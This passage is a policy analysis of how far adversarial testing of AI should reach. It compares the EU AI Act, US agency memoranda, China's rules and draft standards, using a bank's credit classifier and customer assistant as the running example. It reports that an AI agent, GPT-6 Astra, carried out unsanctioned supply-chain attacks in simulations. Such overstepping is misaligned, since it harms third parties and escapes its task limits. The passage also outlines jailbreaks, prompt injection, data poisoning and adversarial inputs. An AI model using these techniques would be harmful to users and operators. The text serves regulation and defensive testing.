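CSET came closest to saying which systems should be tested. It divided red-teaming into exercises carried out by the developer's own staff, by outside experts under the developer's direction, and entirely by an independent organisation. It recommended all three for "foundation models, frontier models, and safety-critical AI systems". The list is based on both capability and use, so a small program that controls a train's brakes could qualify as safety-critical, though a credit-scoring classifier probably would not. CSET didn't say how much testing other systems should get. Its earlier *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* described red-teaming as "a single phase" in a broader search for faults.

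The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group whose members include companies that do AI red-teaming, focused more on the kind of test than on which systems to test. Mitchell (2024) reported in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* that the Council stressed the distinction between security and non-security testing. The Council noted that AI was spreading into critical and public applications and called testing a key safeguard, but only as one part of a programme that also includes risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident planning.

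Its reason appears in later comments on a different NIST draft, summarised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*. Organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose security holes differently from bias or false statements. If a tester gets the bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, the security team can reproduce the leak and keep it quiet until they have fixed it. If the credit-scoring classifier turns down too many applicants from one district, the bank needs statisticians and lawyers, and secrecy may be the wrong response. A broad duty that called both jobs "red-teaming" would leave banks unsure which one they had to do.

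The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* warns that existing legal protections for good-faith security researchers may not cover outside testers who probe a model for discrimination or other unacceptable output. That gap would matter more if a testing duty covered thousands of ordinary systems and companies relied on independent researchers for part of the work.

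Abbate and Lekas, who wrote SIIA's submission to NIST, wanted wider guidance and argued that deployers and the firms between developer and deployer should share responsibility for managing misuse. The guidance was to remain voluntary, but SIIA worried that legislators would turn it into law, as it said Colorado had begun to do with earlier NIST guidance. It asked NIST to label as "aspirational" any practice that had no technical guidance. NIST partly addressed SIIA's concerns in its second draft, which expanded the guidance for others in the supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

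HackerOne sells this testing by connecting organisations with outside hackers who look for faults in their products, so it would gain from almost any testing requirement. Even so, Cohen did not ask for a mandate in *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*, but asked the US government to "incentivize" red-teaming of high-risk systems before deployment and periodically afterwards.

Majumdar and colleagues propose the most extensive testing, but they write mainly about how much of each system a red team should examine and say little about which systems a law should cover. Their proposal covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it checks whether the operator would notice a slow decline in performance, and at retirement it looks at what happens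 to stored data and to the people who relied on the system. Testing the model by itself is a separate, smaller exercise that feeds into this one.

They offer this as good practice for organisations but report no trial in which their method found more faults than a narrower one. They also concede that methods from computer security may not fully apply to systems that behave probabilistically. Still, the proposal helps explain a common complaint about model tests. If the bank's real mistake was to let an unproven program decide on loans without any appeal, no number of hostile inputs to the finished model would reveal it.

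Two years after these comments, many of the same organisations still preferred to build on what already exists. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarises replies to a NIST request about AI agents, which are systems that act through other software on a user's behalf. The most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and CSET, was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of creating a new regime.

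### Three ways to write a wider duty

Lawmakers who want adversarial testing to cover more than the most capable models could require it for every system, scale the amount to the risk, or require it only for listed uses. Existing rules contain something like each of these approaches, but most call for testing or assessment in general and don't mention adversarial testing.

No major jurisdiction appears to require adversarial testing of every AI system. The nearest equivalents cover every system within a single class. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. They contain no size threshold, so they cover a start-up's small chatbot as well as a leading company's largest model. They do not apply to firms and research institutes that use generative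 AI without offering it to the public.

Within that class, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment. Chinese standards supply the question banks and pass rates for it. Exposure to the public triggers the rules. Much of their purpose is political control of content, so they show that a government can apply testing rules this broadly, but not how well such rules would protect a bank's customers.

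The EU has adopted something similar for one type of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any other system, whatever its size, where such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get round those safeguards.

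It is hard to see how a provider could be confident of its image generator's safeguards without attacking them, though the regulation doesn't expressly require this. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, confirms that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance.

US rules for AI inside federal agencies are closer to a duty that increases with risk. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 to carry out Executive Order 14110's instructions on the government's own AI. Its strictest requirements applied to systems whose output was a main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affected people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it under conditions close to real use and arrange an independent evaluation,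 unless a senior official granted a waiver. Other systems faced much lighter requirements. For generative AI, the memorandum also encouraged agencies to ask suppliers for red-teaming results.

The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which combines systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety into one category, "high-impact AI". Agencies still have to test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. If an agency can't examine a supplier's code or model, it has to test in other ways, such as querying the system and studying its answers.

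The same administration kept this scope but revoked the order that had set the computing threshold for reports. Choosing systems by their effect on people may therefore have wider political support than choosing them by training compute. But neither memorandum includes adversarial testing among its minimum practices, so an agency could probably comply by measuring how well a system works for honest users. The memoranda also bind only agencies. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute for everyone else, and state law supplies many of the binding rules for particular uses (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

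The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the main example of duties based on listed uses, and they apply regardless of how much computation went into the model. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive field listed in Annex III, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, or is itself such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep it under human oversight, and meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

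Companies do not have to comply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year.

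The EU's stated reason was that delays to the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to when this supporting material was ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text has fixed dates instead. Companies can therefore plan, but they may have to comply without finished standards if the work is delayed again.

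The Omnibus also narrowed the category. An AI system now counts as a safety component on this ground only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient has no safety function, even if the machine is dangerous. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Any of these systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

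### One bank, two systems

Suppose a European bank uses a credit-scoring classifier, trained on its own records, to decide who can borrow. It also offers customers an assistant, built on another company's frontier model, that answers questions and can look up their balances. The table shows what each choice of scope would require.

| Scope | Credit-scoring classifier | Customer-service assistant |
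|---|---|---|
| Most capable models only (EU AI Act, Article 55) | Nothing | The developer tests the underlying model; the bank has no duty under this article |
| Every system (hypothetical) | Adversarial testing by the bank | Adversarial testing by the bank, in addition to the developer's tests |
| Graded by risk (hypothetical) | Thorough testing, because it decides on loans | Moderate testing, rising if the assistant gains the power to move money |
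| Listed uses (EU high-risk category) | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties while it only provides customer service |
| US federal agency rules | Nothing for a private bank; an agency deciding on loans would have to test it | Nothing for a private bank; for an agency, it depends on what the assistant decides |
| China's public generative services | Nothing, because it does not generate content | Covered if offered to the public in mainland China |

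The capability-based rule and the EU's list cover different parts of the bank's AI. The capability-based rule requires testing only for the model behind the assistant, while the list gives the bank duties for the classifier because, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, creditworthiness assessment is among the uses with the December 2027 deadline. The EU has both rules, so each fills some of the other's gaps, but neither covers the assistant as a finished product. The model's developer will have tested it for large-scale dangers, but neither rule requires the bank to check whether a stranger can talk the assistant into revealing someone else's balance. The bank's ordinary security obligations may cover that, which is an argument for extending existing rules rather than writing new ones.

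Lists also produce odd boundaries. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness covers systems that assess individuals but excludes those that detect financial fraud. If the bank used much the same technology to flag suspicious payments, that system would fall outside that entry, although criminals have an obvious reason to attack it. And if the classifier is already in service in December 2027 and the bank doesn't change its design significantly, the duties may not apply to it for years, since the 2030 deadline covers only systems that public authorities use.

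A risk-graded rule deals better with the assistant because the bank can change what the assistant does. It reads out balances today, but if the bank later lets it raise overdraft limits or send payments, a successful attack would do far more damage, even with the same model. A rule based only on the model would not account for this change, and a fixed list might not either.

### Would a universal duty become a checklist?

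The main objection to testing everything is that skilled testers are scarce, so most companies would buy a cheap test, file the report and change nothing. Regulators would receive thousands of these reports and read few of them. Majumdar and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks what the testers found, fixes the important faults and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones.

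The EU's original AI Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. About two years later, legislators used the Omnibus to replace this with a softer duty to take measures that support such knowledge. They explained that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company and added to the burden, particularly for smaller firms. Staff training is different from adversarial testing, and an unpopular duty can still be useful. But the EU retreated from this universal requirement even though it was much milder than red-teaming.

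Supporters of a wide scope answer that every system should get some testing, but few should get the most extensive testing. In *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024), HackerOne asked NIST to explain which tests suit which systems and circumstances, from in-house checks and penetration tests to public rewards for finding bias. It cited as an example a 2021 public review of Twitter's algorithms, in which outside hackers found unfairness that the company had not expected. Majumdar and colleagues likewise say that an organisation needn't fix every risk a red team finds, and should prioritise risks by severity.

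Under a proportionate duty, the bank might start by writing a page on who would want to attack each system and what they could gain. For a chatbot that only gives opening hours, the bank could stop there, perhaps after an automated test. It would have people who understand lending fraud fully test the credit-scoring classifier, and would repeat the test after major changes. This answers much of the objection, because a small firm would not have to test its systems as extensively as a frontier laboratory does. It also makes universal testing nearly the same as risk-graded testing, which most supporters of universal testing would probably accept.

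Proportionality has its own weakness, because someone has to grade the systems. If companies grade their own, they have a reason to understate what their systems do. The Omnibus already makes this possible, since whether an AI system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider declares. If officials do the grading, they need to know what thousands of systems are connected to and when those connections change.

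## The case for making adversarial testing part of robustness standards

A proportionate duty needs somebody to grade thousands of systems, which would be easier as part of checks that companies already carry out. Technical standards are one way to do this. On this view, a separate red-teaming mandate is unnecessary if standards for robustness and reliability already require a system to withstand attack. A bank would test its credit-scoring classifier on applications that fraudsters have altered as well as on applications with missing data, because either could make the classifier give wrong answers.

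EU product law shows how this would work. Legislators write a short, general requirement, and standards bodies fill in the detail, including test methods and performance levels. If the European Commission approves the result as a harmonised standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act uses this system for high-risk AI, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that don't must prove compliance another way, which gives most of them a good reason to use it.

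A standards committee can revise a test method without asking a parliament to amend a statute. The Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so any list of required attacks in that draft would have been out of date before the Act became law. Standards can also cover many sectors, since the same general method could apply to a hospital scanner and a credit-scoring classifier, with details specific to each. The scanner's maker already has to show that its product is safe, and could include resistance to attack in the same safety file without dealing with a second regulator.

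*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adds that standards can provide a comparable baseline for evaluations. Feffer and colleagues found that companies used "red-teaming" for very different exercises, and such a baseline would help with that problem.

Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. In its impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission reasoned that a business would in any case "have to ensure that their product actually works", and that legal requirements were meant to make substandard operators improve. This argument is persuasive for a fraud detector, because the bank loses money when criminals defeat it. It is much less persuasive for a model that helps someone plan a cyber attack, because the product has worked and someone other than the company suffers the damage.

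### Support from industry and government

Industry groups have pressed for adversarial testing to have a central place in standards. In 2025, NIST invited comments on an outline for a standard on testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The outline was part of NIST's "zero drafts" process, in which the agency prepares a text with public help and then submits it to a private-sector-led standards organisation, which can develop it into a voluntary standard.

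TechNet (2025), a trade group for US technology companies, objected that NIST had left red-teaming in an appendix as one item in an "incomplete catalog" of methods. It wanted NIST to define adversarial evaluation in the main text, explain when and how to do it, and make it a core step for high-risk systems. It called such testing "foundational for evaluating the robustness of an AI system". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the same change because adversarial testing can uncover vulnerabilities that conventional methods miss.

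These comments support only part of the position. Someone can want adversarial testing at the centre of a voluntary standard and also want a law requiring it. The comments are also about a general testing standard, which is broader than a robustness standard.

A preference for standards over new rules goes back further. In its 2024 reply to NIST, ITI, another technology trade association, asked the agency to use international standards where possible, such as ISO/IEC 42001, under which organisations can be certified for how they manage AI. Even Executive Order 14110, which set computing thresholds, directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NTIA, an agency within that department, quotes this passage in *Standardize evaluations as appropriate*.

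Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has taken a similar position. Its post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) followed the prime minister's commitment to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI hopes to help developers establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them.

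The post only loosely fits the standards position. It concerns frontier developers, so its scope is close to that of proposals to test only the most capable models. It also puts formal standards last, after companies and governments have worked out which practices help.

AISI says the matter is urgent because AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and because risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. Article 15 of the AI Act contains the robustness requirement for high-risk systems, but Nolte and colleagues note that providers need not meet it during development and testing unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A standard for finished products would therefore apply too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory.

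Governments have begun some of the international work. AISI belongs to a network of institutes whose ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network completed its first best-practice guidance around its July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI (2026). Britain and Canada have since agreed to collaborate on interoperable AI security standards and to identify priorities for common international standards, according to a statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

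### How EU law separates accidents from attacks

In the EU, a standard that covered only what the AI Act calls robustness would leave out attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. The comparison below follows the analysis by Nolte and colleagues.

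| | Article 15(4): robustness | Article 15(5): cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trouble | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
| Level required | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", using solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures named | Technical and organisational, such as backup plans | Technical only |
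| Closest research field | Non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noisy data | Adversarial robustness, such as resisting altered inputs |

Under this scheme, the bank has a robustness problem if a new data supplier records income in a different format, and a cybersecurity problem if a fraudster adjusts an application until the classifier accepts it. Both may lead to the same bad loan, and machine learning researchers would call both robustness problems.

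The EU also once treated resilience to attack as part of robustness. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the Act later drew on. Their principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attack and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission first separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act, where it moved attacks to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues take this to be a remnant of the earlier approach.

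The difference in wording may affect how hard a provider has to try. Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, but Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as explaining that this means "as resilient as possible". Against attackers, a system need only be "resilient". They conclude that the Act appears to set a stricter duty for robustness than for resistance to attacks. They suggest this may be because errors and faults are mainly within the provider's control, while attacks by outsiders are less so.

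That would mean the bank owes more care over a faulty data feed than over a gang of fraudsters. This reading of the words is plausible, but the policy behind it is debatable. An attacker looks for a system's weakest point, while an accident hits it only sometimes, which could justify more care against attacks. The practical gap is probably small, because both duties depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act's rules on risk management allow some risk to remain.

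The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 adds another complication because it defines cyber threats broadly enough to include unintentional causes. The AI Act presumes that a system certified under that law meets its own cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. Nolte and colleagues warn that this definition conflicts with the AI Act's narrower one. A provider could use a certificate based on the broader definition to satisfy the narrower requirement.

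Supporters of the standards approach can accept most of this. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for specifications on both robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider that followed both would have to consider accidents and attacks. The label matters less than making sure that neither committee leaves a type of failure for the other to cover. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, a 2026 analysis of the high-risk requirements, gives this some support. It finds that Article 15 addresses a broader range of AI-specific risk sources than any other article it examined. These sources include lack of robustness, data poisoning (tampering with training data) and hostile inputs.

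The attack paragraph also has gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation but finds its list of vulnerabilities poorly suited to AI agents. The list concentrates on training data, models and their inputs, whereas an agent also acts through other software. Nolte and colleagues would treat a vulnerability as specific to AI if replacing the model with fixed, human-written rules would remove it. Replacing the bank's classifier with a written lending policy, for example, would stop a trick that works only because the classifier has learned a misleading pattern. It would not stop a thief who has stolen an employee's password, so the theft is an ordinary security problem.

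How strict these duties are will depend on the detail in the standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the definition of robustness and the provisions around it remain underspecified. Nolte and colleagues add that standards can fall behind the technology. A standards committee may still act faster than a parliament, but EU legislators recently postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards were late.

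### Which tests are tests of robustness?

A robustness standard can easily cover attacks on a system's function, whatever EU law calls them. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data. Suppose the bank's classifier judges 90 out of 100 ordinary applications correctly, but only 60 out of 100 after testers have altered them to deceive it. A standard could require the bank to reduce that drop of 30 percentage points. The same calculation works if the applications contain typing errors. Adversarial testing adds harder inputs to a procedure that engineers already use.

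Jailbreaks, attempts to get past a model's refusals, fit the same procedure if refusing counts as intended behavior. A model that refuses a plainly worded dangerous request but grants it when it is cleverly reworded has failed to keep performing as intended.

Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness in the Act's sense. AISI also treats them somewhat like security holes. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how to adapt vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting software flaws so the maker can fix them, to cover ways of bypassing AI safeguards.

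However, Article 15(5) leaves some doubt about whether ordinary users count as attackers. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who logs in to the bank's assistant with her own account is in one sense authorised. A lawyer could reply that she is not authorised to make it reveal another person's balance. It is less clear whether the article applies if she persuades the assistant to help her write a fraudulent letter, since that involves no access to anything private. A standard could remove the doubt by stating that ordinary users count as possible attackers.

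The standard would also have to specify what the assistant should refuse. The AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the provider states that purpose. If the bank describes its assistant as a tool for answering account questions, a tester has no agreed basis for calling the fraudulent letter a failure. A standard could include a minimum list of refusals for every public chatbot. But someone would first have to find out which dangerous things a powerful general-purpose model could help with.

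Finding those abilities requires testing for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how companies run these tests.

Even a perfectly run robustness test would miss such abilities. A model might give expert help with a biological weapon in 90 out of 100 attempts, and do so just as often when testers add spelling mistakes, switch languages and feed it misleading information. Its performance has not fallen, so by the usual measure it is completely robust. That makes it more dangerous to the public, because a criminal can rely on its help.

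The remedies differ too. The bank wants its classifier to perform better if it fails under attack, but when a model is too capable in dangerous areas of biology, its developer may want to make it perform worse. AISI has studied one way to do this for protein models, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. It found the method effective and selective but not necessarily durable once somebody trains the model further. There would be no reason to include such filtering in a standard that covered only whether performance held up.

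A standard could avoid part of the problem by stating that a model's intended behaviour includes never helping with weapons. Testers could then record every piece of dangerous help as a failure, and a company that sold online access would have to strengthen the model's refusals. But the model would still have the underlying ability, and anyone who stole a copy or downloaded an open one might remove the safeguards. The developer would need to know about the ability when deciding how tightly to guard the model, or whether to release it.

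AI agents complicate the division a little. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. The model did this without instructions from a criminal, so a standard could treat it as a failure to perform as required, provided the standard required agents to stay within the limits of their task. Some of the behaviour that worries people about frontier models therefore belongs in reliability standards, but how much damage such an attack could do remains a question of capability.

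Article 55 of the AI Act places adversarial testing in its clause on evaluating models for systemic risk and covers cybersecurity in a separate clause. Nolte and colleagues describe the testing as a way to ensure cybersecurity, which understates its purpose. They also found that the Act sets no explicit robustness requirement for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, so that part of the Act currently has no robustness duty to which such testing could be added.

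### Could other standards cover dangerous capabilities?

Supporters of standards can reasonably reply that robustness is only one subject a standard can address. Risk management standards could require a developer to consider what a malicious user might do with a model, and evaluation standards could specify how to find out. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on research priorities in AI safety, similarly separates risk assessment, including evaluations of systems, from verification, which it describes as assessing whether a system works as specified.

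EU law already contains a duty that standards could build on. Besides meeting Article 15, providers of high-risk systems must assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that this duty partly makes up for the limits of Article 15. A risk management standard could therefore require the bank to consider how a dishonest customer might misuse its assistant, and to test for it, without a separate red-teaming law.

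The reply is weaker for frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between problems on which scientists lack consensus, problems where frontier AI conflicts with or challenges established risk management frameworks, and problems where companies fail to do what experts agree on. Standards are well suited to the last kind, because the committee can write down the agreed practice and auditors can check for it. Where scientists disagree about how to measure a danger, the committee may have to choose between vague wording and a premature rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls its own account of capability assessments a snapshot of current practices because the science is changing so fast.

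Moving capability tests into an evaluation standard also changes the original claim, because robustness standards would no longer contain all adversarial testing. Somebody would still have to decide which developers must follow the evaluation standard. A harmonised standard gets its legal effect from a statute such as the AI Act. Without such a statute, a developer can ignore the standard unless its customers or insurers require it.

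*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release. But AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Better standards would improve its tests but wouldn't give it access to models that companies chose not to share.

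The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to look at the lack of statutory powers for model access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published on 18 November, lists this among the gaps in Britain's approach, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. The first item on its list is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Engineers on a standards committee can say how to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but they have no particular authority to decide how much of that help the public should accept.

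## What the current robustness and security standards require

The EU does not yet have an official standard for how a bank should attack its own credit-scoring classifier. By December 2026 it had given legal effect to only one standard under the AI Act, which covers how a company organises its quality management. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, and the robustness standard has little more than a title and a start date. China already sets numerical pass marks, though only for services that generate content.

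### From the statute to a test

Article 15 of the AI Act obliges the bank to make its classifier resilient to attack, but does not specify a test or a required score. In May 2023, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to turn such duties into technical requirements. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

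Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN". When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Normally the committee then revises the text and the members hold a second, formal vote.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that in October 2025 the two organisations shortened this procedure to make up for lost time. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry would skip the formal vote. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a security researcher points out during the enquiry that a test misses an important attack, but the draft passes anyway and the Commission accepts it, companies could rely on the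 weaker test until the next version appears.

Outsiders have also had trouble following the development of EU AI standards. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

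A published standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials first compare the text with the Act and submit it for citation only if it reflects the law accurately. Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it gains the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers.

Only EN 18286, on quality management, has become a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 14 October as the date the harmonised status took effect. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the presumption of conformity applies to Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. Article 17 requires providers to have written testing procedures,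 among many other things. An auditor could therefore ask the bank for its testing procedure, but following EN 18286 would not show that the classifier can withstand an attack.

The last step is conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself. The bank would check its classifier against the Act's requirements, prepare the technical documentation, sign a declaration and add the CE marking. AI in a product that already needs an outside assessment goes through that product's usual procedure. The provider of a biometric system may do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has issued in their place.

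General-purpose models have no such route yet. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for them as of October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission's AI Office has hired contractors to develop tests for cyber risks. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, they are a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory. The consortium aims to standardise adversarial testing and evaluations of offensive cyber capability for advanced general-purpose models, and Capgemini will also carry out assessments on demand. ITPro suggests that this could lead to mandatory audits before deployment. Even if it does, the consortium's work concerns cyber risks,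 so it would not change how other risks, such as biological ones, are tested.

### The cybersecurity draft

JTC 21 wrote prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, to support Article 15(5), the Act's paragraph on attacks. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, it went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than planned, and has a publication date of 12 January 2027. If the Commission then takes about as long as it did with EN 18286, the bank could have a harmonised standard by April 2027, roughly eight months before the bank's duties begin.

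CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a free sample of the draft, includes the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and the table of contents. The draft is for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems can use it too. The bank would therefore use it for the classifier and could choose to use it for its customer-service assistant. The draft does not cover conventional security, such as protecting servers and passwords.

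The drafters deal with five sources of trouble:

- data poisoning, which targets the data used to train the model or the data it looks up while running;
- model poisoning, which targets the model itself or a ready-made component that the provider builds on;
- adversarial examples and model evasion, which target the input, such as a loan application altered to deceive the classifier;
- confidentiality attacks, which target secrets such as the training data, the model's parameters or its hidden instructions; and
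- model flaws, which are exploitable weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation.

For each of these, the draft has sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Control means limiting the damage over time while the system keeps running. To counter altered loan applications, for instance, the bank might flag unusual combinations of answers, pass them to a human, retrain the classifier, and cap the amount lent without a second check. A further section covers generative models, including large language models, but it is only about a page long and has no such breakdown.

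The testing requirements are in clause 11, of which only the headings are public. They list tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, tests for exploitable faults in the model, and "composite and red-team testing". In this draft, "adversarial testing" is one kind of test among several, probably the kind that uses altered inputs. Other headings cover when to test during a system's life and how much the tester should assume the attacker knows.

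The clause ends with acceptance criteria. According to the scope, the draft contains "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. But the sections on red-team testing and acceptance criteria both start on the same page as the next clause, so neither can be longer than a few paragraphs, and a detailed set of pass marks for each attack is unlikely. The provider probably has to set its own pass marks within some general rules.

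The introduction gives providers a lot of discretion. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. The drafters also state that nobody can eliminate every risk and that they offer no guarantee against all attacks. This is sensible, since researchers still have no reliable defense against adversarial examples, but it also means that two banks could follow the standard and have quite different levels of protection.

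The definitions help answer the earlier question of whether an ordinary user can be an attacker under Article 15(5). The draft defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which somebody gives a system crafted instructions to make it behave "contrary to its intended use". The drafters note that it mainly affects systems that treat users' messages as instructions. A customer who logs in with her own account could therefore count as the attacker. However, the definition depends on the intended use, which the provider describes.

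The draft does not seem to cover dangerous capabilities. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. A model that gives expert advice to a criminal while working normally does not cause such an incident.

### The robustness standard has only a title

Work on the robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body. The entry gives the title, start date and responsible committees, but not the scope. Earlier plans combined accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of the same series. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. The August date may therefore reflect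 a reorganisation more than a new start.

The timing still looks bad. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says the cybersecurity project started in November 2024, so it took eighteen months to reach public enquiry. At that pace, the robustness draft would get there in February 2028, two months after the bank's duties begin. The committee may go faster if it can reuse earlier work. If it can't, providers will have to work out for themselves what "as resilient as possible" means for errors and faults, unless the Commission uses its power to issue common specifications.

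Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring more resilience against accidents than against attacks, yet the standard on attacks will probably come out first.

### When a classifier counts as robust

International standards bodies have been working on robustness for longer. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, which Portail Qualité lists among the published standards, covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of test inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and human judgement. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The bank can use the series to assess its classifier's robustness, but the series doesn't set a required level.

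The standard formal definition concerns whether small changes to an input can alter the output. Let f(x) be the classifier's decision on an input x, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest change the tester wants to consider. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

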